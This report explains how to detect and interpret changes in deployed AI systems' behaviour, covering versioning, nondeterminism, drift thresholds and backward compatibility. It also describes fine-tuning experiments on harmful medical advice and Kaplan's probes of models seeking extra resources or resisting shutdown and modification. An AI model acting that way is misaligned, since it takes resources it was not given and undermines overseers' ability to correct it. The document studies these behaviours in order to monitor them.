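# Measuring behavioural continuity and unexplained change in AI systems over time

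## What can change in a deployed AI system, and how users see it

Behavioural continuity is the degree to which an AI system keeps responding to the same inputs in the same way across time and versions, apart from ordinary randomness. It matters in practice because most people use systems such as ChatGPT and Claude as hosted services, with the model running on the provider's computers. The provider can replace the model or alter the software around it at any time without changing the name users see. A user who thinks the answers have become worse or different usually has no direct way to check whether anything has changed.

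Some people type into a chatbot on a website or in an app. Others write programs that use the API (application programming interface), sending requests to an endpoint, the address where a hosted model accepts them. Providers make firmer promises about the API than about the chatbot.

### The layers behind one name

The core of a deployed AI system is a large language model. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set in training and determine how it turns input text into output text. Today's deployed models do not learn from their conversations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which developers freeze the weights before release, collect feedback, train a new version and then swap it in. The weights therefore normally change when a provider replaces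 one version with another, which it can do without renaming anything. OpenAI's *Changelog* has an entry on 5 May 2026 for `chat-latest`, a name for whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and entries for new versions on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. OpenAI updated it again on 7 October. A program that sent the same request to `chat-latest` throughout that period could have received answers from five versions.

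The system prompt is text that the provider or an application developer places before the user's message, normally where the user can't see it. Adding a sentence that asks for brief answers makes replies shorter without changing the model's weights.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and settings. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, the harness has looked up a stored note and added it to the text the model receives. If the provider changes how the harness chooses notes, the model can answer the same question differently even though its weights have not changed.

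Many current models also work through a problem in text before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much of this they do. Users who don't change it get the provider's default. OpenAI made `medium` the default for GPT-5.5 when it released the model in April 2026, so the new model name gave customers a reason to check the setting. If a provider lowers the default inside a chatbot, users see no new name and may notice only that the chatbot makes more mistakes on hard problems.

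Sampling settings control how random a model's word choices are. With more randomness, a support bot that nearly always looked up an order before replying will skip the lookup more often.

Routing decides which model or group of machines handles a request. A service might send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. If it moves the line between easy and hard, the answers to questions near that line change. Routing can also go wrong. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites errors at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16 per cent of requests.

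Finally, providers can change the hardware a model runs on and the precision of its arithmetic. To save money, they can store weights as less precise numbers (quantisation), and the rounding can alter answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that repeatedly samples endpoints and flags changes. In December 2025 it flagged a model hosted by Parasail, whose team confirmed that it had switched hardware supplier after a machine failed. A month earlier, the service had compared several companies hosting one model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. It detected a change in nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint, but none in the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator.

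### Why one question has many answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For each position it computes a score for every token it knows, converts the scores into probabilities, and in ordinary use draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The conversion is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the best known of the sampling settings. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out.

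*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support agent has four possible next steps, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first four columns of figures below come from the paper. The last column, calculated from those four, gives the chance that two identical requests lead to different steps.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request | Two runs differ |
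|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 53% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 68% |

At a temperature of 1, then, two customers with the same complaint would more often than not see the agent do different things, even though nobody had changed the system. Small differences also grow, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. In an agent (a system that acts through tools as well as writing text), one different token can lead to a different database query, a different result, and a different decision about a refund.

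The behaviour of such a system is therefore a probability distribution over possible outputs, and it changes when that distribution changes. A stable distribution routinely produces different answers to the same question, so two different answers do not show a change. The distribution can also change while its most likely output stays the same, so matching answers do not rule out a change. In the table, for example, "look up order" is the most likely step in every row.

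In practice, the same request can get different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the top-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which the open model Qwen3-235B was sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

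The cause is how computers add. They keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A busy server handles many people's requests together in a batch, and the software orders its additions differently for batches of different sizes, so one user's answer depends slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, had attributed the varying order to how the chip schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation and has good evidence. When it used replacement software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. A separate speed test took 42 seconds with this software and 26 without it. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that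 serving frameworks have begun to adopt such software, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes prompts that produce one text when run alone and another when run in a batch.

These rounding differences matter when the model is nearly undecided between tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across chips and batch sizes and found significant variation for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly any near 0 or 1. Long chains of reasoning contain many near-ties, and one changed token early on can alter everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran small open models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across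 the 12 combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers shift the score substantially. On the larger MATH500 set, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

Noise and change cannot always be separated. When a provider spreads requests over mixed hardware, its endpoint is "always somewhat unstable", as Leshin and colleagues put it. If the provider moved permanently to one kind of chip, part of that noise would become a lasting difference.

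### Snapshots, aliases and what a fixed version leaves open

Developers who want stability can request a snapshot, a name that refers to one fixed model version, rather than an alias, which the provider can point at newer versions. The two can look alike. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in names starting with that generation. Auto-updated Gemini aliases move to each new stable version as soon as it is available, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*.

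OpenAI's assurances that a model stays the same under a fixed name have always been about the API. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) recorded its reply to early complaints of declining quality, that the API's models "are static", and pointed out that the reply left out ChatGPT. Willison (2025) later quoted Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, who said that the company would release any changed model under a new API name, with `chatgpt-4o-latest` as an explicit exception. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights to confirm this. The assurances also don't cover everything that shapes an answer. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, which converts pictures into a form the model can use. It announced the fix and told customers that some image tasks might improve, but did not change the model's name.

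Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID but says that the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) and the sampling logic can all change. It advises developers who notice odd behaviour on a previously stable ID to regard an infrastructure update as "the most likely cause". That is reasonable only after the developer has ruled out chance and changes in their own software.

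Snapshots also expire. OpenAI's *Deprecations* warns that preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice of retirement, so pinning a version only postpones a change of weights. Finding out when an alias moved to a new snapshot is hard too. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a user asked when `gpt-4o` had started to point to its August 2024 snapshot. A reply listed the snapshot each alias currently pointed to, but not the date of the switch. People who use only the chatbot have even less information, since they may see a product name and no version.

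### Three explanations for a worse week

When a user complains that a chatbot has got worse, the provider may have changed one of the system's layers. How the user works with it or what they expect from it may also have changed. For example, a programmer who did well with short scripts may have moved on to a large codebase, a conversation may have grown to hundreds of messages, or a rival product may have raised the user's standards. Or nothing may have changed, and random sampling produced a few bad responses in a row. Users can't easily tell these causes apart, and more than one can apply at once.

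Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to several Claude models through the web interface, three to five times each. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test, then failed a test for safe encoding the next day. They thought this suggested a silent infrastructure change. They may be right, but so few runs cannot rule out chance. Suppose a system never changes and writes passing code 80 per cent of the time. With three runs a day, the probability of no failures on the first day and at least one on the second is 0.8³ × (1 − 0.8³), or about 25 per cent. The possible causes they list for an observed change include ordinary randomness, as well as new weights, new safety policies and changes in serving.

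A record made before the trouble started, with the exact prompts, the settings, and many answers to each prompt, would help separate the explanations. The user can then send the same prompts again in a fresh conversation with stored memory off. If they succeed as often as before, the likelier explanation is that the newer tasks are harder or that expectations have risen. If the success rate has fallen, the next step is to compare the fall with a null test, which is the difference between two sets of answers from a system known not to have changed. Detecting a fall from 80 to 60 per cent with the usual statistical safeguards takes roughly 80 runs before and 80 after, which is more than most people expect, so remembering better answers is not enough.

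Further comparisons are needed to find which layer changed. If the chatbot's answers have changed but a pinned snapshot behind the API still gives the old ones, the cause is probably the chatbot's prompt, harness, router or choice of model. For a model with public weights, anyone with the hardware can run a reference copy under fixed software and compare the hosted version with it. A changelog entry from the same day is useful evidence, though the timing may be a coincidence. Usually only the provider can confirm the cause, as Parasail did.

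If the comparison reveals a change, how to interpret it depends on how large and sudden it was and whether anyone knows its cause. These are separate questions, since an overnight jump may have a documented cause and a gradual change may have none that anyone has found.

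## Defining continuity, shift and explained change

Two measurements of the same AI system nearly always differ a little, so a definition of change has to say how much difference counts. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, do this with a threshold. They consider a series of versions $M_0, M_1, \ldots, M_T$, each of which results from an intervention on the one before, such as further training or a new prompt. A metric $B$ gives every version a score for some behaviour, for example the percentage of requests it refuses. A behavioural shift occurs at version $t$ when

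$$|B(M_t) - B(M_{t-1})| > \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a threshold that depends on the metric and on what people use the system for. An improvement counts as a shift just as a decline does. Every verdict also belongs to one metric. If a model's refusal rate doubles while its accuracy in arithmetic stays the same, it shows a shift on the first measure and continuity on the second.

The paper illustrates the definition with an imaginary medical chatbot. The original version tells people to get help at once in response to 85 per cent of prompts that describe an emergency. Extra training on medical facts raises the figure to 90 per cent, and a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step then lowers it to 20 per cent. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the 70-point fall counts as a shift. The new prompt does not change the model's weights, so a "version" here means the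 model together with its instructions.

### Choosing the threshold

The definition does not specify who chooses $\varepsilon$. Chishti and colleagues have the deployer, the organisation that builds a product on someone else's model, choose it, because a provider's release notes do not cover what each application needs. The deployer writes a "production contract" with measurable limits, and any update that breaks a limit goes to review before adoption. In their coding assistant example, more than 95 per cent of the database code must pass its tests, all structured output must follow the required format, and there must be no security violations.

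These limits apply to the score itself, whereas $\varepsilon$ applies to the change in it. Under a 95 per cent floor, a fall from 100 to 96 passes, but a smaller fall from 95.5 to 94.5 fails. Deployers can use a floor to check whether the output is still good enough to use, and a limit on change to check whether the system still behaves as it did.

The choice of threshold can determine whether a change counts as a shift. Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on harmful medical advice (fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples). The model recommended urgent care in response to 29.0 per cent of 93 emergency prompts before fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent afterwards. This fall of 18.3 points is a shift under their threshold of 10 but would not be one under a threshold of 20. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 8.6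 to 29.0 points, so the data are hard to reconcile with no change but compatible with a true fall of 9 points, which would not meet the threshold of 10. The definition compares measured scores and has no rule for this uncertainty. A stricter definition could require the whole interval to lie beyond the threshold, in which case this experiment would not establish a shift.

Chishti and colleagues say they set their thresholds by intuition, and they leave calibration as an open problem. Strict thresholds may raise too many false alarms, and lenient ones may let serious regressions through. A sensible minimum is the difference that a null test produces, since any smaller threshold would flag noise. How far above that minimum to set the threshold depends on the harm a change could do. A 2-point fall in emergency advice may matter more than a 10-point change in how often a chatbot uses bullet points.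 A provider and a customer can apply different thresholds to the same figures and disagree in good faith about whether the model has changed. If they fix the threshold before seeing the figures, neither can choose it to get the result they want.

### Small steps and a fixed reference

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a large change that arrives in small steps. Suppose a score starts at 90 and each of ten updates lowers it by 3 points. No update crosses a 10-point threshold, yet the score ends at 60. The remedy is to compare every version with a fixed reference, here the original version:

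$$|B(M_t) - B(M_0)| > \varepsilon$$

The difference grows from 3 points to 6, 9 and then 12, so the fourth update triggers the flag. Drift here means movement away from the fixed reference, whether in one step or many.

Comparing each version with a fixed reference can also miss large changes. If the reference scores 90 and the next two versions score 82 and 98, both are within 8 points of the reference, although the last update moved the score by 16. After a deliberate improvement of 15 points, every later version at the new level would trigger the flag until someone adopted a new reference. But comparisons with a new reference leave out any drift that built up before it, so a team that resets the reference at every release is only comparing consecutive versions. Comparing each version with both the reference and the previous version takes little more work than making one comparison, provided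 the team has kept the original scores and the prompts and settings used to produce them.

Change-point detection uses the whole series of scores instead of two at a time. Ciaperoni and colleagues suggest it as a way to find candidate versions at which a shift occurred. Some methods work on a finished record and look for the dates at which cutting it into segments makes the scores within each segment most alike. Others run as the scores come in. One of the oldest of these is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which adds up shortfalls from an expected score:

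$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + (B_0 - B_t) - k\bigr)$$

Here $B_0$ is the expected score, $B_t$ is the newest score, $k$ is a small allowance for noise, and the sum starts at zero. The method raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$.

With an expected score of 90, an allowance $k$ of 2 and a limit $h$ of 10, a lasting drop to 86 adds 2 to the sum at each weekly check and triggers the alarm at the sixth. A 10-point threshold would never catch this fall, because the score is only 4 points below the expected score. A single week at 81 adds 7 to the sum, which then falls by 2 a week until it reaches zero if the score returns to 90. The last time the sum was zero gives an estimate of when the fall began. A second sum with the sign of the difference reversed catches rises. Smaller values of $k$ and $h$ catch changes sooner but raise more false alarms, so CUSUM still leaves the problem of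 choosing a threshold.

### What an average hides

All of this works on a summary score, which can hide a lot of change. Suppose an old version answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly and its replacement answers 850, so accuracy rises by 5 points. If the new version fails 100 questions that the old one got right, it must also get 150 right that the old one failed, but the accuracy score reflects only the net gain of 50. With the same two totals, the new version could have failed anywhere from 0 to 150 of the questions the old one got right.

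Scoring each type of task separately can reveal changes that a single overall score can mask. When Chishti and colleagues compared Claude models, the database and authentication code stayed stable while tasks with structured output changed more. But each category score is still an average, so it can mask differences between tasks within that category.

A finer comparison goes request by request. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose one for systems that choose among a few kinds of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. They measure the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

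$$\text{outcome-change rate} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

In this formula, $x$ is a request drawn from those the system normally receives, and $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ produces for it. A support system might answer 60 requests in 100 and pass on 40, both before and after an update. If it now answers all 40 that it used to pass on, it must be passing on 40 that it used to answer, and the outcome-change rate is 80 per cent.

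Abbas and colleagues point out that a high rate is not necessarily a failure, since the new outcomes may be better. The measure also misses a change from a right answer to a wrong one, because both versions answered. Finally, the formula assumes that a system always produces the same outcome for a given request. In the earlier customer-support example, two runs of one unchanged system at a temperature of 1 would choose different steps 53 per cent of the time, so the same rate between two versions of that system would not be evidence of a change.

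### Negative flips and backward compatibility

Where answers are right or wrong, the comparison can count losses separately from gains. A loss, called a negative flip, is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) use a score called backward trust compatibility, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. In the example, this is 700 out of 800, or 87.5 per cent. Srivastava and colleagues credit the idea to Bansal and colleagues, who studied how people work with AI systems and observed that a more accurate update can still break users' expectations. The score counts correct answers and does not measure users' trust.

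Other software can depend on old behaviour too. Srivastava and colleagues describe a finance department that scans receipts and checks company names against a list of known fakes, such as "G00gle llc.", spelled with zeros. Engineers retrain the scanner on more data and its overall accuracy rises, but it now sometimes reads zeros as letters. It reports the fake name as "Google llc.", which is not on the list, so the fraud goes undetected.

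Their companion measure, backward error compatibility, is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. In the example, the new version makes 150 errors and the old version also made 50 of them, so two thirds of the errors users meet after the update are new to them. The measure matters most when a model is nearly perfect, because trust compatibility can then be very high even if every remaining error is new.

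Some incompatibility arises without any intended change. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on identical data and varied only the random starting values and the order of the examples. Both models in a pair averaged about 70.5 per cent accuracy, but the second got 5.5 per cent of the cases that the first got right wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, report the same effect in image recognition. Two networks that differed only in their starting values both scored 78.3 per cent, yet disagreed on 10.4 per cent of the test images. If half of those disagreements were images that only the first network got right, replacing it with the second would introduce errors on 5.2 per cent of all images with no gain in accuracy.

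Yan and colleagues also showed that developers can reduce flips separately from errors. In one experiment, they retrained the same type of network and 6.44 per cent of all cases were negative flips. Training the new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on images the old one had classified correctly, cut this to 2.35 per cent and left the error rate almost unchanged. A developer who measures only accuracy therefore has no reason to expect continuity.

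Yan and colleagues calculate the negative flip rate by dividing negative flips by all cases. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the same name but divide by the cases the old version got right. Readers comparing published rates have to check which denominator each paper uses.

| Measure | Calculation in the example | Result |
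|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | 850/1,000 − 800/1,000 | +5 points |
| Negative flip rate (Yan and colleagues) | 100/1,000 | 10% |
| Negative flip rate (Sheng and Lu) | 100/800 | 12.5% |
| Backward trust compatibility | 700/800 | 87.5% |
| Backward error compatibility | 50/150 | 33.3% |

These measures were first developed for models that sort inputs into categories, and had to be extended for language models. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) also count cases where both versions are wrong but give different wrong answers. They argue that users learn to work around familiar mistakes. For example, someone who knows that an assistant always leaves the year out of a date can add it, but that habit stops helping if the assistant starts swapping the day and the month instead. For summaries and other free text, which are rarely simply right or wrong, they score how closely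 each version's output matches a reference text. They report the share of texts whose score fell and the average size of the fall. The size is needed because the share counts even trivial falls.

Sheng and Lu counted negative flips between successive releases of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, rose by 2.1 points, but the newer model got 365 of the older model's 1,245 correct answers wrong, or 29.3 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the newer model got only 31 of the older model's 1,196 correct answers wrong. The largest proportional loss came between two versions of Mistral on the harder MATH problems, where accuracy rose by 1.8 points but 248 of 449 correct answers became wrong. The older Mistral had solved few of the 5,000 problems, so some of its successes may have been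 narrow.

If an update flipped only the answers the older model was unsure of, users could guess where it would make the model worse. This was largely true of the Qwen update on MMLU-Pro. In 81 per cent of comparisons between a question that flipped and one that didn't, the older model had been less confident about the one that flipped. On a set of programming tasks the figure was 45 per cent, no better than chance, though there were only 15 flips.

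Sheng and Lu ran the models at temperature zero so that random sampling would not cause flips. In ordinary use, sampling can cause many. An unchanged system with an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly will, on a second run, fail 20 per cent of the questions it got right on the first. Its compatibility score would be 80 per cent, worse than in the example with the real update. A single answer to each question is therefore not enough to measure compatibility in a chatbot that samples its words.

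Developers also use the negative flip rate for changes smaller than a new release. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) gives a finished model the option of declining to answer, and uses the rate to limit how many correct answers the model loses as a result.

### Pace and explanation

Whether a shift that passes the threshold is gradual or abrupt is a separate question from whether its cause is known. The following classification is original to this report, not standard in the literature. The abrupt examples were described earlier, but the gradual ones are invented, because showing that a real change was gradual takes a long series of measurements.

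| | Announced at the time | Traced afterwards | Unexplained so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | A provider lists each of many small updates, and their effects add up | Engineers find that a growing document library has slowly altered an assistant's answers | A score slides for months and no changelog entry matches |
| Abrupt | OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.4's image encoder in March 2026 | Parasail's switch of hardware supplier in December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4's database function failing a test it had passed the day before, if this was a change at all |

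A change in behaviour can be gradual or abrupt, and it can be explained or unexplained. People often compare a gradual, explained change with an abrupt, unexplained one. If users react worse to the abrupt one, the reason could be its speed, the missing explanation or the combination. Separating these would also require testing a gradual change without an explanation and an abrupt change with one.

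Where a change belongs in the table depends partly on the observer. Someone who tests a model once a month can't distinguish a single jump from thirty small daily steps. A change can also move from one column to another. The 2025 faults in Claude's serving systems were unexplained to customers until Anthropic published its account, though its engineers presumably knew the cause before then. "Unexplained" therefore describes what the public knows at a given date, and the provider may know more.

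Announcing an update does not necessarily explain every change in behaviour that comes with it. A provider may disclose that it has released a new version without knowing that the version is worse than the previous one at recognising emergencies, and that decline would still need an explanation.

### What an explanation has to establish

A provider could claim to have traced a change based on anything from a matching date in a changelog to a full laboratory study. Ciaperoni and colleagues set a demanding standard, with ten requirements for explaining a shift between two versions. Their experiment with harmful medical advice illustrates the main ones.

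The measurements must be aligned, meaning both versions answer the same prompts under the same settings and the same method scores their answers. Otherwise, a difference may come from the test rather than the model. The explanation must also be specific to the intervention. Any fine-tuning might have disturbed the model, so Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a placebo version from the same starting model in the same way, but on correct medical advice. The placebo version recommended urgent care for 36.6 per cent of the emergency prompts, compared with 29.0 per cent before training, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the harmful content of the training data caused the fall.

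In a test on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, adding the words "but it's probably something serious" to the prompts made the original model recommend urgent care significantly more often. The words had hardly any effect on a version trained on harmful medical advice, but they also had no significant effect on a placebo version trained on creative writing. The test therefore gives no grounds for blaming the medical training in particular for the lost sensitivity. With only 93 prompts, however, it does not prove that the placebo version had lost the sensitivity too.

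Another requirement is a causal test. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the two versions of the small Qwen model differed most at the third-to-last layer. While the harmful version was writing, Ciaperoni and colleagues replaced its internal values at that layer with those of the original. Urgent-care recommendations partly recovered, rising from 10.8 to 22.6 per cent. The same replacement at an early layer did not help. Putting the harmful version's values into the original model lowered its rate from 29.0 to 10.8 per cent. The late layer therefore plays a part in the shift, but the incomplete recovery suggests that it is not the whole mechanism. Finding the right layer was harder in three bigger models. By the standard measure, their versions differed most at the last layer, where replacing the values just reproduces the original model's answers, so the team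 had to choose earlier layers by other means.

An explanation should also identify the onset, the point at which the internal change first appears. In this experiment, the team know what caused the shift, but they did not examine intermediate stages of the training, so they do not know whether it was gradual or abrupt. Their report on the case lists the onset as an open item. Finally, traceability requires a record that links each claim to the prompts, training data, settings and model versions behind it, so that someone else can check the work.

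Outsiders can meet only part of this standard. They can align and repeat their measurements, but they can test placebo versions and intermediate stages only if the provider makes those models available, and they need access to the model itself to run tests on internal values.

One objection is that a detailed causal account is often unavailable and may not be necessary. Ciaperoni and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that evaluation alone is enough. They reply that tests show what changed and when, but cannot predict the next shift or identify a targeted repair. They add that a model may pass an audit and then fail after a minor update, and that regulators increasingly ask for evidence of causes. Their reply is strongest for a provider that has to fix the model. Their experiment does not test the claim about predicting shifts, since it explains a single change that the researchers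 deliberately produced.

A deployer usually faces a narrower decision. Under the scheme of Chishti and colleagues, when an update breaks a contract, the deployer adapts the prompt, revises the workflow or switches to a fallback, and then tests again. None of these steps requires knowing which layer changed. If a hospital's chatbot stops sending people with chest pain to emergency care, the hospital has enough reason to withdraw it that day. The cause matters when the hospital decides whether a repaired version is safe to bring back, because a repair that restores the advice on the tested prompts may leave the same fault in place for emergencies that nobody tested.

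## Experiments that change a model on purpose

When a test of a commercial model finds no change, outsiders cannot tell whether the model stayed the same or the test was too weak. With a model whose weights are public, researchers can make a change of known strength and check that the test finds it. Ciaperoni and colleagues compared one harmful version of a model with one placebo. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) built a graded series of harmful versions and worked out the smallest change his questions could detect. He released the study on 18 October 2026, and no independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared.

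### Questions and doses

Kaplan uses three sets of questions to measure what he calls a model's disposition, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests. One set tests self-interest by checking whether the model turns down resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needs. Another tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, for example whether it would let its operator shut it down. Each of these two sets has 30 underlying questions, called stems, with six paraphrases per stem, for 180 prompts per set. The third set consists of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, without paraphrases.

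A separate language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sorts the replies into categories. Replies about self-interest are classed as seeking the extra resource, declining it or hedging, and only declining counts as aligned. Kaplan chose the categories and approved every stem himself. Someone who thought hedging was reasonable caution would get different rates from the same replies.

The study uses two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Only Qwen has a phase in which it can reason in text before answering. Kaplan trained versions of each model on answers to the same medical questions and varied only the share of answers that were subtly harmful, which he calls the dose. The reference is the version trained only on correct answers. Drift is a version's aligned rate minus the reference's, in percentage points, so a negative figure means the version is aligned less often than the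 reference.

The reference model, trained only on correct advice, serves the same purpose as Ciaperoni and colleagues' placebo. That training alone lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points in Llama and by 31 in Qwen with its reasoning off, compared with the unmodified models. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they show why he did not use the unmodified model as the reference.

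A control also has to match in less obvious ways, such as response length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in length explained most of an effect in which a few good examples seemed to undo harmful training almost at once. Once the lengths matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective training.

### Readings from an unchanged model

Every version in Kaplan's study answered every prompt twice. Comparing a version's two sets of replies provides a null test, because the true difference is zero. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. Kaplan calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for each difference. About one in twenty of these intervals should exclude zero, or two in 40. Two of 40 did so on self-interest, one of 40 on oversight and none on harmful requests, so the intervals are not too narrow for comparisons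 of this kind.

A null test has to copy the real comparison, including its sample sizes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a monitor that compares 500 reference outputs with the latest 100 from a deployed system. Suppose its designer estimates the noise by splitting the reference outputs into halves of 250. An average of 250 outputs varies less than an average of 100, so the designer sets the threshold too low. The threshold is meant to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time, but an unchanged system crosses it about 90 per cent of the time.

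Kaplan's null test has a smaller mismatch. Both sets of replies in the test came from the same server, but he ran many of the harmful versions of Qwen on different servers from the reference. Readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so he warns against treating differences of that size in those comparisons as drift.

He also divides the noise by source. Scoring the same replies twice shows how inconsistent the classifier is, and the null test shows how much the model's own answers vary. The remaining variability reflects real differences between versions that vary from question to question. In the self-interest comparisons, the classifier accounted for 2 to 16 per cent of the variability and the models' randomness for 73 to 96 per cent. When the classifier scored 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5 per cent of the time. More questions would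 therefore improve precision much more than a better classifier.

### Errors that an AI judge can introduce

A judge model that scores consistently can still score consistently too high or too low. A month before the drift study, Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) used similar methods to test whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers from 1 to 7. Claude Opus 5 ranked a sample of them in much the same order, but its scores differed by a constant 0.36 points. A team that switched from one judge to the other between two measurements would therefore see a 0.36-point change even if the model had stayed the same, which is more than the 0.3 points Kaplan treats as the smallest difference of practical interest.

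Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out if it scores both versions. This is true when the versions are identical, which is why the null test works even with a poor judge. When they differ, errors can still distort the size of the difference. The classifier he used for medical answers detected only 77 per cent of answers known to be harmful, so a true rise of 10 points would show up as about 8. The biases also cancel out only if they affect both versions equally. A judge that scores long answers higher would distort the comparison if an update made answers longer.

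Judges may also favour models like themselves. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, re-tested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models and found that this self-preference was one of only three effects that had grown stronger. Kaplan tested a Llama model and a Qwen model, and his classifier is also a Llama model, although he writes that it comes from a different family than either. Any favouritism would apply to both of the Llama versions being compared, so it should largely cancel. He also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro rate the replies, and its ratings showed the same declines in Llama's self-interest.

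Judges can agree on overall results even when they disagree on individual cases. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, a study of harmful fine-tuning, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges score the same replies. The judges agreed on which of the 36 training runs had produced a dangerous model but disagreed about many individual replies.

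### The smallest change a test can find

Paraphrases of one question tend to get similar replies, so 180 paraphrased prompts carry less information than 180 unrelated questions. Kaplan therefore calculates his intervals by resampling whole stems, keeping each stem's paraphrases together. A computer draws 30 times at random from the 30 stems, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the drift for that selection and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Treating every reply as independent would have made some intervals much too narrow, because the similarity between paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to three.

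The small number of questions limits many other studies too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that studies of harmful fine-tuning typically rely on small sets of questions, from fewer than ten to around fifty. Collecting thousands of replies to eight questions measures a model's behaviour on those eight precisely but gives little information about its behaviour on others.

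The spread of the resampled results gives the standard error (SE), the typical size of the chance error in the estimated drift. The minimum detectable drift follows from it:

$$\text{minimum detectable drift} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE} = 2.8 \times \text{SE}$$

A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level reports drift when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drift is exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all estimates fall below that threshold and the test misses the drift. If the true drift is 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.84 above the threshold, the test detects it 80 per cent of the time.

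With 30 stems, the smallest drift that Kaplan's self-interest set can detect is about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. For the set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift is 11 to 23 points. Much of the variation arises because yes-or-no outcomes vary most when a model gives the aligned answer about half the time and least when the rate is near 0 or 100 per cent. Qwen with reasoning on gives the aligned answer about 95 per cent of the time, and Llama about 63 per cent.

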